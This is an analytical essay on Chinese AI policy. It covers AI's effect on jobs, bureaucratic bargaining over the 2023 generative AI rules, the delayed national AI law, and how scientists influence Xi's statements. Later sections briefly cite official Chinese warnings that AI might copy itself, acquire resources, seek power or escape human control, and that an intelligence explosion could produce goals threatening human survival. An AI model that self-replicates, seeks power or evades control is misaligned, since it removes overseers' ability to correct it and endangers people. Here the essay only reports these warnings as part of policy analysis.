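Job advertisements provide some evidence that it has begun. Bloomberg examined about 10 million of them from July 2021 to June 2025 and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 10 percentage points more than in others, according to The Insider's *В Китае с 2021 года число вакансий в профессиях, уязвимых для ИИ*. The Straits Times' *Xi's AI ambitions collide with China's fragile employment market* reports that Peking University researchers found a similar pattern in accounting, editing, sales and programming when they studied more than a million postings from 2018 to 2024. But total vacancies halved in the period Bloomberg studied, partly because the economy slowed, and a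 slowdown can affect office work more than other work even without AI.

Unemployment figures show less. The urban rate was about 5% in the spring of 2026, and there had been no wave of mass layoffs like those at American companies, according to The Wire China's *Balancing AI Pains and Gains* (2026). Youth unemployment, which excludes students, was 18% in September, according to UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. That is very high, but only 0.3 points higher than a year earlier. Cai thinks this is because companies slow their hiring before they restructure, and he calls the present a "brief period of calm". He may be right, but the figures would look the same if the danger were small.

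The optimists also have evidence. Huanqiu argued in 2026 that new industries were short of people, with 3.5 openings for every qualified AI technician and 5.2 for every robotics specialist. Those openings may help engineering students, but they are not much use to a 50-year-old clerk. *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳*, a study based on the annual reports of Chinese listed companies, offers stronger evidence. It found that companies which used AI employed more people, because they became more productive, won business and expanded. This happened only where lower prices brought in many more customers. The study also found that companies in the same industry that did not use AI employed fewer people, so some of the new jobs had moved from one company to another.

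Soochow Securities, a brokerage, argues instead that low wages and a large rural workforce give Chinese employers less reason to automate than American ones. Most economists in the Chinese debate disagree. If Chinese workers are too cheap to replace, AI will also raise productivity more slowly. That would be a problem for the development-first advocates, who count on AI to make up for a shrinking workforce.

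### The employment plan arrives

In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised an official document on AI and jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). The document took nine months to appear. In the meantime the State Council ordered officials, in its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys. Bloomberg reported in July that the government had, for the first time in decades, left a numerical target for new urban jobs out of a five-year plan.

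The State Council's General Office published the promised document on 23 October. It contains 18 tasks, many of them about training and new occupations. One passage tells local governments to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries. Sinification says it is new for a body with this much authority to call so plainly for slower adoption. The document gives priority to AI in dangerous jobs and in those that employers struggle to fill. It also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them find other work.

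*What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes assessments of employment risk for some large AI projects, but the plan only "encourages" companies to adopt most of its measures. Local governments must also still meet the AI+ adoption targets, and the plan includes no guidance for officials when those targets conflict with protecting workers. Cai had asked for much more. His June article proposed an unconditional basic pension for all older people and a move from minimum wages to living wages, both of which would be expensive for the state.

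A labour arbitration case that the Beijing authorities publicised in December 2025 had already given workers firmer protection. A technology company had dismissed an employee because AI could do the job, and argued that this was a "material change" in circumstances, which can justify ending a contract. The arbitrator ruled that such a change must be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. Rulings like this protect people who already have jobs, but companies that cannot easily dismiss staff may hire fewer graduates, who are the ones now struggling.

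### What the public thinks

Most Chinese people seem less worried than the economists. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, so they probably missed some of the older and rural people who use AI least. The answers also predate most of the past two years' progress in AI and many of the layoffs.

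Censorship could affect the result in two ways. Some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes, so the poll would overstate their optimism. Others may be sincerely optimistic because they hear little bad news. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving systems, state media have compared worried taxi drivers to the Luddites, and China allows no independent trade unions to take up the drivers' cause. If the optimism is sincere, the poll would measure opinion correctly, but layoffs among people's own relatives could change that opinion quickly.

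Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap. Chinese users get capable chatbots for free and use AI in their shopping, maps and hospital apps. Many have also seen technology improve their lives within a generation. But by August 2026, ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) was describing a more anxious mood, and frustrated jobseekers were publishing "unemployment diaries" on the social network Xiaohongshu. Someone can believe that AI will do more good than harm and still expect to lose a job to it. The question was also not about how fast companies should develop frontier models, so the 69% does not show that the public opposes a pause.

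### Less waste, same frontier

Overcapacity gives Beijing a reason to cut spending whatever Washington does. Officials who fear punishment for empty computing centres will build fewer centres, and banks that doubt the centres will find customers will lend less. Neither requires a treaty or foreign inspectors. So far, though, the government has tried to direct the boom rather than end it. In July 2026 the NDRC cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in new investment in computing networks by 2030, while urging builders to match projects to demand.

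Spending less in this way might speed up frontier development. If Guangxi gives up its computing centre, the money, electricity and engineers can go to a hub that serves DeepSeek or Alibaba. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, argued in 2023 that building one foundation model after another wastes resources, and that developers should build many applications on a few models. Baidu makes a foundation model and would benefit from having fewer rivals, but his reasoning is sound. Following it would lead to fewer, better-funded laboratories, with no limit on what they build.

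Concern about jobs also leads to policies other than a pause. Existing models can already do much of a clerk's work, and they would keep replacing clerks even if every laboratory stopped training new ones. To protect those clerks, a government has to slow adoption or pay for retraining and pensions. The October document accordingly regulates workplaces, not training runs. Cai's argument could support a cap on capability, since he expects AGI to spare no occupation, but he has not drawn that conclusion. In the same article that asks for basic pensions, he calls AI a strategic high ground that China must secure.

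## Are these groups factions?

Cai Fang and others hold views from more than one side of this debate, which makes them hard to sort into camps. Foreign accounts of Chinese AI policy often describe camps anyway, and this can easily lead to talk of factions.

Whether these groups are factions matters for a pause. A cautious faction might win power and agree to one, but its rivals could abandon the agreement after the next reshuffle. If the groups are instead ministries that bargain with each other, each would want something in return for its support. If the top leaders decide such things by themselves, foreigners gain little from knowing which ministry is friendliest.

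### What would count as a faction

A faction is a group with a stable membership and a shared interest that promotes its own candidates or policies against a rival's. In "A Factionalism Model for CCP Politics" (1973), the political scientist Andrew Nathan traced factions in the Chinese Communist Party to personal ties. A senior official promotes and protects junior officials, who support that official in return, even on questions they care little about. Members of a faction should therefore side with each other on unrelated issues, such as AI and property taxes.

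In the 2000s, observers of Chinese politics often described two such networks, one of officials who had risen with Jiang Zemin in Shanghai and one of officials who had worked with Hu Jintao in the Communist Youth League. Scholars argued about how united either network was, but they could list members and name the posts for which the two backed different candidates.

Nobody has published a membership list for any of these AI groups. The frontier-risk scientists come closest to a stable membership, since the same few people repeatedly sign statements, but they control no ministry and have no known candidate for any high office. The security establishment has offices and budgets, but these are divided among its ministries and the armed forces. Economic sceptics disagree among themselves about how powerful AI is. The Party conceals its personnel disputes, so hidden ties may exist, but there is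 no public evidence of them.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg offered a different model, which scholars call "fragmented authoritarianism", in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied large energy projects and found that, below the top leaders, no single body could impose a decision. Ministries and provinces often have the same rank, so neither can give orders to the other. Sichuan, for example, would lose land to the Three Gorges reservoir, while provinces downstream would gain protection from floods. The bodies involved had to trade concessions or pass the dispute upwards.

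Under this model, officials' views come from their jobs. An official who moves from the economic planning agency to the internet regulator should start to worry more about content and less about growth, whereas a member of a faction would keep the same allies after the move.

Xi has reduced the room for such bargaining. In 2018 the Party turned several of its informal leading groups, including the one on cyberspace, into permanent commissions above the ministries. That year the political scientist Susan Shirk described Xi's system as a return to personalistic rule. Central control now extends to lawmaking. In its 2026 work plan, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress commits to referring important legislative matters, and any major problems in drafting, to the Party's central leadership. The Central Committee also approved the State Council's plan for the same year (techieray,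 2026, *Ctrl+AI+Reg*).

Ministries can still haggle, but they cannot easily keep haggling once Xi has ruled. Centralisation may also cause delays, because officials who once settled disputes among themselves now wait for a busy leader to do it.

### Three accounts of the split

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, published in August 2024, was the first prominent report of a split. It described "doomers", who think AI might destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want it to advance quickly. Their debate had led to a turf war between regulators. The industry ministry was telling researchers to test models for threats to people, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. Most security officials thought falling behind America was the greater risk. According to The Economist, these disagreements had pushed a national AI law off the government's agenda,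 and the decision would ultimately be Xi's.

Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition with China. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee argues that Americans mistake the Chinese debate for their own. Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. The main tension in China is between speed and control, meaning the Party's command of information, data and social order. Lee puts the MSS and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed. The scientists who worry about frontier models are a smaller community with much less authority.

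In a July 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan see less of a contest between groups. They describe a leadership that tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. Economic growth usually leads to tighter control too, because a government with a healthy economy can risk frightening its companies.

China's recent AI policy can be divided into four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, the state spent heavily on AI and regulated it lightly. In the second period, Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, growth rebounded to 8.4% in 2021, and the authorities felt able to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion and write strict rules for algorithms. The third period began in late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT ended that confidence. Growth fell to 3.1% that year, youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following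 June, and regulators became more lenient. The fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. For the first time since 2017, technological confidence and economic conditions were pushing policy in opposite directions.

None of these accounts describes factions in Nathan's sense. Lee concedes that the two camps blur and that every institution answers to the same Party centre, and the turf war that The Economist describes is between offices. The accounts differ on whether officials' fixed preferences or the leaders' changing mood better explains policy.

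### Ministries that change sides

The accounts from 2024 and 2026 put several of the same institutions in different places.

| Institution | August 2024 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Cautious | For speed |
| NDRC | For speed | For speed |
| MOST | For speed | Linked to the frontier-risk community |
| Security bodies | Mostly afraid of falling behind | For control |

Only the NDRC stays put. If these were factions, half the government would have switched allegiance in two years without anyone reporting a defection.

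A simpler explanation is that The Economist and Lee were asking different questions. The Economist asked who feared dangerous models, while Lee asked who wanted political control. The security bodies can fear falling behind America and also want to control what Chinese people read. Chen Yixin takes roughly this position in the essay Lee relies on. Sheehan (2024) made a related point in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published in the same month as The Economist's report. He wrote that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

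Each ministry also has several jobs. MIIT promotes AI in factories, and it guided the industry alliance whose members promised to set risk thresholds. An observer's impression of MIIT would depend on whether they met its standards experts or its industrial planners. MOST funds research and helped write the rules for reviewing its ethics. The Economist quoted Yin Hejun, the science minister, in favour of speed, but he also asked officials, in an essay for the CAC's magazine, to give development and governance equal emphasis.

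The CAC's record is just as mixed. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, wrote in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in November 2026 that a risk report linked to the agency could pass for a Western safety memo. The report covers attacks on power and transport systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. So although Lee lists the agency first for its content rules, it is also one of the main official voices on the danger that worries Yao and Zeng.

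Zhu Songchun also appears on both sides. The Economist named Zhu as an accelerationist in 2024, and Fu placed Zhu among the sceptics a year later. In between, Zhu again rejected the American path to AGI, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*. Zhu's views are consistent, because someone can want to develop AI quickly and still reject the American route.

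Opinion can also shift across the whole community at once. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and near the top by early 2026. Sheehan compares these surveys to focus groups, so the exact ranks mean little, and the participants may have differed between surveys. But such a large shift in two years suggests that members of this community respond to events more than they defend a faction's line.

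### What happened to the generative AI rules

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the best test, because both the draft and the final text are public. The CAC published the draft on its own on 11 April. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, with the word "interim" added to the title.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products that serve the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public |
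| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Outputs | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Users | Must give their real identities | No such clause; providers sign service agreements with users |
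| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Checks before launch | Security assessment and algorithm filing for all public services | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fines of their own; warnings, orders to correct and suspension of service |
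| Politics | Content must reflect socialist values and must not incite subversion | Essentially the same |

The deleted and weakened clauses would have cost developers a great deal, and some were impossible to obey, since nobody can guarantee that a model trained on much of the internet contains only true statements. The political clauses, which matter most to the CAC, stayed in. New passages in the final text encourage companies to share computing power and the state to build public collections of training data.

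This looks like a bargain in which each side kept what it valued most. The CAC kept its filing system and political requirements, and the economic ministries got rules that companies could accept. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and clearly belongs on the side of control, signed the softer text along with the NDRC and MIIT. If this had been a contest between factions, the losing side would more likely have been missing from the signatories or had its main demands removed.

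The Carnegie account explains the direction of the change. China had just discovered how far behind it was, and its economy was weak. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI and for an environment that favours innovation, and mentioned risks too. Ministries that wanted softer rules could now cite the top leadership. The quick settlement also suggests that the Politburo's signal mattered, because agencies of equal rank can argue for years when nobody senior wants an answer.

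But the leadership's mood does not fully explain the April draft. ChatGPT had shocked Beijing five months earlier, yet the CAC still wrote demands that might have stopped Chinese companies from releasing a competitor. Singer and Sheehan say the regulators were following their established approach. Agencies' habits change more slowly than leaders' priorities, and the regulators softened the draft only when others objected. Companies and scholars were among the objectors, so the episode cannot show how much of the softening was due to the NDRC.

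The CAC then adapted, registering 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, so it does not simply oppose faster AI development. At the end of 2025, the authorities were still weighing innovation against censorship of chatbots, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

### The law that stays in preparation

China has no general law on AI, and slow progress toward one is the main evidence for The Economist's claim of deadlock. Two annual plans are relevant to the timing, and people often confuse them. The State Council's plan lists bills the government is drafting, while the legislature's plan lists bills its Standing Committee expects to review. Both have a lower tier for bills still in preparation, which may wait for years.

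The AI law entered the State Council's plan on 6 June 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) records it as a draft that the government was preparing to submit, which is the plan's lower tier. Some foreign observers took the listing for a timetable. For example, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the government would submit a draft in 2024.

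The legislature had made no such commitment. NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows China's legislature, counted 39 bills scheduled for review that year and another 23 on a backup list. An AI law was on neither list. On AI, the plan included only research into legislation on its "healthy development". In May 2024, however, the State Council put the draft AI law on its own preparatory list for a second year (Geopolitechs, 2024).

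The published plans therefore do not support the claim that the government dropped a law due in 2024 from its agenda that summer. The legislature had never scheduled the law, and the State Council still had it in preparation. The Economist may have learned of a private decision to delay it, and the State Council did drop it from its list the following year. But the public record shows that the bill had been in the lower tier for two years before it was dropped.

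The other piece of evidence for a deadlock is a speech on 11 July 2024. The Economist reported that the official responsible for the law had warned against putting either safety or expediency first. The speaker was almost certainly Wang Hongyu of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, who addressed a conference on internet law in Beijing that day. Geopolitechs's summary of the speech suggests that Wang leaned towards development and was not caught between two equal camps. He said there was no need to exaggerate AI's risks and that too much emphasis on safety could cost China its competitive position. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles with a red flag. Many people blame the act for holding back British carmakers.

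Wang also wanted to proceed in stages. Courts and officials should first stretch existing laws to cover AI. Local governments or the State Council could then make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles. Short laws and amendments would deal with urgent problems, and a general law covering what these had in common would deliberately come late. Geopolitechs predicted that the general law would take at least two or three years, and more than two have passed without one.

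Events have largely followed Wang's sequence. The revised Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI, the CAC and other agencies issued rules on labels and agents, and cities and provinces began writing their own AI laws. In October 2026, Outlook, a magazine published by Xinhua, described the local laws as exploratory work for national safety rules.

Officials became more enthusiastic about a national AI law in 2026, but mostly in speeches. In March the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026* (2026). On 11 May, in the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, called this a priority on 27 May, according to Global Times'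 *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

The lists of bills give AI less prominence. *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a full translation by China IP Law Update, lists 14 draft laws that the State Council intended to submit and another 28 that it was preparing, including laws on pharmacists and blood donation. None is an AI law. The legislature's plan still has AI in its preparatory group, for research and drafting, with review to follow as circumstances allow. "Priority" in May 2026 thus meant that officials wanted to work faster on a law they had not yet scheduled.

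The NDRC has since become the law's most prominent supporter. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported on 31 July that the NDRC's spokesman had promised to speed up the AI Law. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no such law.

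Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the same briefing, adds that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and could run supervised experiments in particular industries. If "whole life cycle" includes development in the laboratory, the law could cover the internal research that the 2023 rules exempt. So the ministry that Lee puts on the side of speed is promising some of the broadest controls in Chinese AI policy.

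Bureaucratic interest explains this better than a change in views. When only the CAC regulated AI, a new law might have given it more power over the economy, but if the NDRC leads, the law gives that power to the NDRC. An expert interviewed by China Media Project in 2024 said the leaders had come to see AI governance as a matter of national power, rather than one of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has found another way to keep its influence, by using the technical committee TC260 to update its safety framework every year.

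Disagreement probably contributed to the delay, because a general law has to settle which agency is in charge, a question that narrower rules can avoid. That would explain why the same ministries could agree on rules for labels and agents but not on a general law. Events at home also matter. Sacks observes that China often writes rules after an incident, when the Party needs to show that it is listening, and gives the example of taxi drivers in Wuhan who protested against driverless cars. A wave of incidents in 2026 could have made a general law more attractive to every ministry at once.

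### How to tell the accounts apart

The evidence so far best fits a picture of ministries bargaining under a leadership that can end the argument. Lee's account helps show what each agency wants most, as long as readers don't treat the two sides as permanent. Singer and Sheehan better explain why agencies gain or lose influence at a particular time. The Economist was right that powerful people disagreed, but its evidence for a deadlock over the law was weak.

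Outsiders would learn more from a draft of the law than from more interviews. The State Council's plan names the agencies that draft each scheduled bill. In 2026, for example, it assigned the revision of the rules on internet information services jointly to the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. If the AI law moves up to that list, the agencies named will show who won the dispute over jurisdiction, or whether the leadership made the rivals share it. The legislature also usually publishes bills for comment and reviews them more than once, so readers could compare versions, as they can with the 2023 rules. Changes that match the interests of particular ministries would point to bargaining.

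Evidence of factions would come from officials' careers, and the investigation of Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, is an opportunity to look for it. If officials who owed their posts to Chen lost control of AI policy across several ministries, and their replacements shared a different patron and reversed that policy, the case for factions would become much stronger. Following individual officials as they change jobs would also help, because bureaucratic interest would not easily explain why a planner who moved to the CAC kept arguing for the NDRC's position.

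The Carnegie account is difficult to test at present. Confidence is high and growth is weak, so the account allows for both tighter and looser rules. Beijing has moved in both directions, with a national campaign against abuses of AI in the same year as an ambitious push for adoption. The test would be clearer if American laboratories suddenly pulled far ahead, as OpenAI did in 2022. Singer and Sheehan's reasoning implies that Chinese regulators would then relax their rules within months, whichever agency had written them. If regulators instead tightened the rules because the new American models had frightened Beijing, the account would also need to include fear of the technology itself.

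## Do scientific advisers change what the leadership does?

If ministries bargain until the top leader ends the argument, a scientist who persuades that leader could matter more than a ministry. In 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful figure, and persuaded him to back a research programme, which they had within nine months. Nobody has found a similar case involving the dangers of AI, although Xi and his colleagues now describe those dangers partly in words that scientists used first.

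Scientific advisers' influence on leaders is hard to prove. The scientist must have made the argument before the leader did, and in similar words, and even then the leader could have heard it from someone else. Money, laws and enforcement are better evidence than speeches because leaders have to give something up for them.

### The letter to Deng Xiaoping

Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun had all worked on China's nuclear weapons, missiles or satellites. In early 1986 they feared that China would fall even further behind because of technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space, and Eureka, a European research programme. China could not buy this technology or afford to match all of it, so the four men proposed that Chinese teams keep up with foreign work in a few chosen fields.

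They dated the letter 3 March. It reportedly reached Deng through a son-in-law who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, bypassing the ministries. Two days later Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a quick decision. Some 200 experts drew up a plan. When officials disagreed over whether it should serve mainly military or civilian purposes, Deng chose civilian. By November the leadership had approved the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the letter, with about 10 billion yuan to spend over 15 years. Some of that money paid for early Chinese AI research, under the heading "intelligent computers".

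The letter almost certainly mattered, because the request, Deng's comment and the budget followed one another so quickly. The four scientists might never have written it without Reagan's programme, but they were the ones who told China how to respond.

Deng's decision was easier because the scientists were asking for faster development. Institutes and ministries gained money from it, and nobody powerful lost much. Faster development also suited the way the Party thinks about science. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay by Nicholas Bequelin in The Ideas Letter, traces China's approach to technology partly to the role of science in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. A scientist who warns Xi that AI is moving too fast has a harder task, because Xi would have to restrain companies, provinces and perhaps the armed forces. China's decision to stop testing nuclear weapons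 would be a closer precedent for that kind of restraint.

### A lecture, a letter and a line in a Party decision

The Politburo held its first study session devoted to AI on 31 October 2018. The lecturer was Gao Wen, the scientist who told the Hong Kong forum eight years later that development is paramount. Xi called for the "healthy development" of AI and said that it must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The State Council had already used those three adjectives in its 2017 plan, so they did not originate in Gao's lecture.

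In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the expert committee on AI governance that Xue Lan chaired. The first binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect only in March 2022, after the leadership had turned against the big internet companies for other reasons. The session may have encouraged officials to start work on ethics, but it is a poor explanation for rules that took effect more than three years later.

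Andrew Yao had more personal access to Xi. In June 2024 he wrote to Xi to mark 20 years of teaching in China, and Xi wrote back. In the published text, Xi praised Yao's teaching and research and encouraged him to train more innovative talent at home, but did not mention the dangers of AI. Some foreigners saw the reply as support for Yao's side of the debate, because it came a month after he and others had warned in *Science* about losing control of AI. The reply shows that Yao kept Xi's favour despite the warnings, which probably reassured younger scientists, but it doesn't show that Xi agreed with him.

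A month later the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy for years ahead. Its decision included a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation used by two Concordia AI researchers for DigiChina. This was one of more than 300 measures, others of which promoted the AI industry.

The Party's study guide, which explains the decision to officials, was more forceful. According to The Economist, it told them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and called for regulation before harm occurs. The magazine added that Xi was said to have edited the guide personally. Even if he did, the guide has a hundred questions and answers on subjects ranging from land to taxes, so his approval of this answer is weak evidence that it mattered to him.

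Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had signed the Beijing statement on red lines four months before the 2024 plenum. However, China had also signed the declaration of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, and the CAC had been writing rules for chatbots since early that year. Whoever drafted the plenum's sentence about AI oversight could have drawn on any of these, and the sentence is too short to show which.

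### "Unprecedented" risks

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture at the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025. Helen Toner, in a comment for DigiChina, described Zheng as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, fields some distance from the large models then attracting attention. He is also known for "hybrid-augmented intelligence", in which people remain part of a machine's decision process. The State Council made this a research priority in its 2017 plan. For both sessions, the Politburo chose an eminent engineer rather than one of the scientists who warn of extinction.

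Xi nevertheless went further on risk than he had in 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that no Chinese leader had called the risks of AI "unprecedented" before, and that the official report gave safety a whole paragraph, while such texts usually give it a sentence or two. Xi also asked for "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response". The phrase was new, but Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the ethical norms that Xue's committee wrote in 2021 and in the government's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025. An adviser's idea may therefore have reached Xi after officials had spent years turning it into routine policy.

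Scott Singer saw a more direct influence on Xi, who said that AI could be a "global public good". Singer traced the term to international statements such as the one Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Venice in 2024. But the scientists had called AI *safety* a global public good, whereas Xi applied the term to AI itself, which suggests that China will share its technology with poorer countries. Xi had also used the term for Chinese Covid vaccines in 2020, so he knew it before the Venice statement.

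In June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested judging whether the scientists behind CnAISDA were gaining influence at home by how seriously top leaders discussed frontier risks at that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and whether concrete commitments followed. At the conference, Li Qiang spoke of balancing development and security and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, but he announced no new duties for Chinese developers. The AI+ adoption targets followed a month later. That autumn, the legislature added a promise of stronger risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law, but set no targets for it. Both halves of Xi's message led to action, but officials got much more precise instructions about adoption than about risk.

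### From red lines to technical standards

The CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework matches the scientists' warnings more closely than anything Xi has said. In the first version, of September 2024, TC260 described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power (Outlook India, *AI 'Breaking Loose'*). The scientists had included self-copying and power-seeking among the red lines in their Beijing statement six months earlier. The CAC is unlikely to have drawn such specific ideas from its long experience with online content.

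TC260 went further in the second version, in September 2025, making the prevention of loss of control a guiding principle and mentioning risks that could threaten human survival. The third version, in September 2026, states that companies must label AI-generated content and register models before release, according to UDN's summary of a New York Times report. Both duties already existed in binding rules, so the government was restating them rather than imposing a new limit on dangerous models.

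The committee's authorship makes the advisers' influence plausible, because experts from universities, laboratories and companies help write Chinese technical standards. To get self-copying by AI onto a list of risks, they need to persuade only the other members of a drafting group, not Xi. The list places no burden on companies until someone attaches obligations to it.

Some obligations have begun to follow. The May 2026 policy on AI agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users keep the final decision. Outlook India reports that officials are also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes would be the first in the world. Companies in China are legally required to follow mandatory standards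 but may ignore recommended ones.

The gap between the scientists' advice and government policy is largest on the risks they consider most dangerous. As of September 2026, Chinese law did not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Many developers do not publish the results of voluntary tests either. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies released safety results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to UDN. If the government had fully accepted the scientists' case, it would probably have required weapons-risk tests early, because testing before release is much less disruptive than a pause and the CAC already runs a system of tests.

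### What Li and Xi said in the summer of 2026

In January 2024 Li Qiang told the main Davos meeting that people must control machines and that AI development needed a red line. In June 2026 he warned the "Summer Davos" meeting about losing control of technology. The Standard quotes him as saying, "If governance in this area fails to keep pace, there could be serious consequences." By then he was describing the danger as increasingly prominent, so he had become more worried, or at least wanted to sound more worried. But his use of "red line" does not show that he was listening to the scientists, because Chinese officials have long used the phrase for limits of many kinds, including the minimum area of farmland the country must keep.

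In April, shortly before Li spoke, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and foreign colleagues met at the Royal Society in London and warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Tsinghua AIR published their warning in Chinese on 27 May as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Li's remark was too general to trace to the warning. Chen Yixin's September essay was much closer to it, since he also argued that AI lets less skilled people carry out serious attacks. But Chen runs an intelligence service and could have got this point from his own staff.

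On 8 July, Xi told a gathering of China's leading scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of technologies such as AI was "increasingly evident". The passage appears in *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (2026), a commentary from the Party journal *Qiushi* that the newsletter Sinocism translated. In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

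The Shanghai line is the best evidence that advisers have influenced Xi's words. The 2021 norms from Xue's committee already contained it, along with a right for people to stop an AI system at any time. China repeated the call for human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and TC260 added it to the framework. In 2026 Xi said almost the same thing at the country's main AI conference. By then the idea had passed through so many offices that he may not have known where it came from. Advice often reaches leaders indirectly like this. Logogram uses Matt Sheehan's term "world of ideas" for the intellectuals who inspire and frame Chinese policy before officials write it.

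Xi did not adopt Zeng Yi's idea of slowing AI development. In a February interview in People's Daily (2026), Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. He added that the usual way of training models on human feedback would very probably fail with a superintelligence, and that the world needed an efficient international body with real power to act. It is remarkable that the Party's main newspaper printed this. But the interviewer had just accused some developed countries of driving towards superintelligence at full speed, and Zeng agreed that those countries had a special duty to hold back, so a Chinese reader could take it as advice for Americans. When China Daily ran an English version, it added that the views were not necessarily its own.

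In Shanghai five months later, Xi asked for both speed and steadiness. He accepted that people must stay in control, but he did not call for the slower pace that Zeng thought would help them do so.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also mentions another reading, that the article expresses the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

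If recursive self-improvement kept speeding up, machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for this in 1965. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is less alarming because *baofa* can also mean a burst or an outbreak. Some Chinese readers took it in that looser sense, but the warning about survival is hard to soften in the same way.

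An official framework from TC260 had mentioned threats to human survival a year earlier, but engineers and compliance staff read that document, whereas Party officials across the country study *Qiushi*. Sheehan's claim is about the outlet's authority, so it can be true even if policy had not changed. Officials who read the article learn that the subject is respectable, but not that they should do anything differently.

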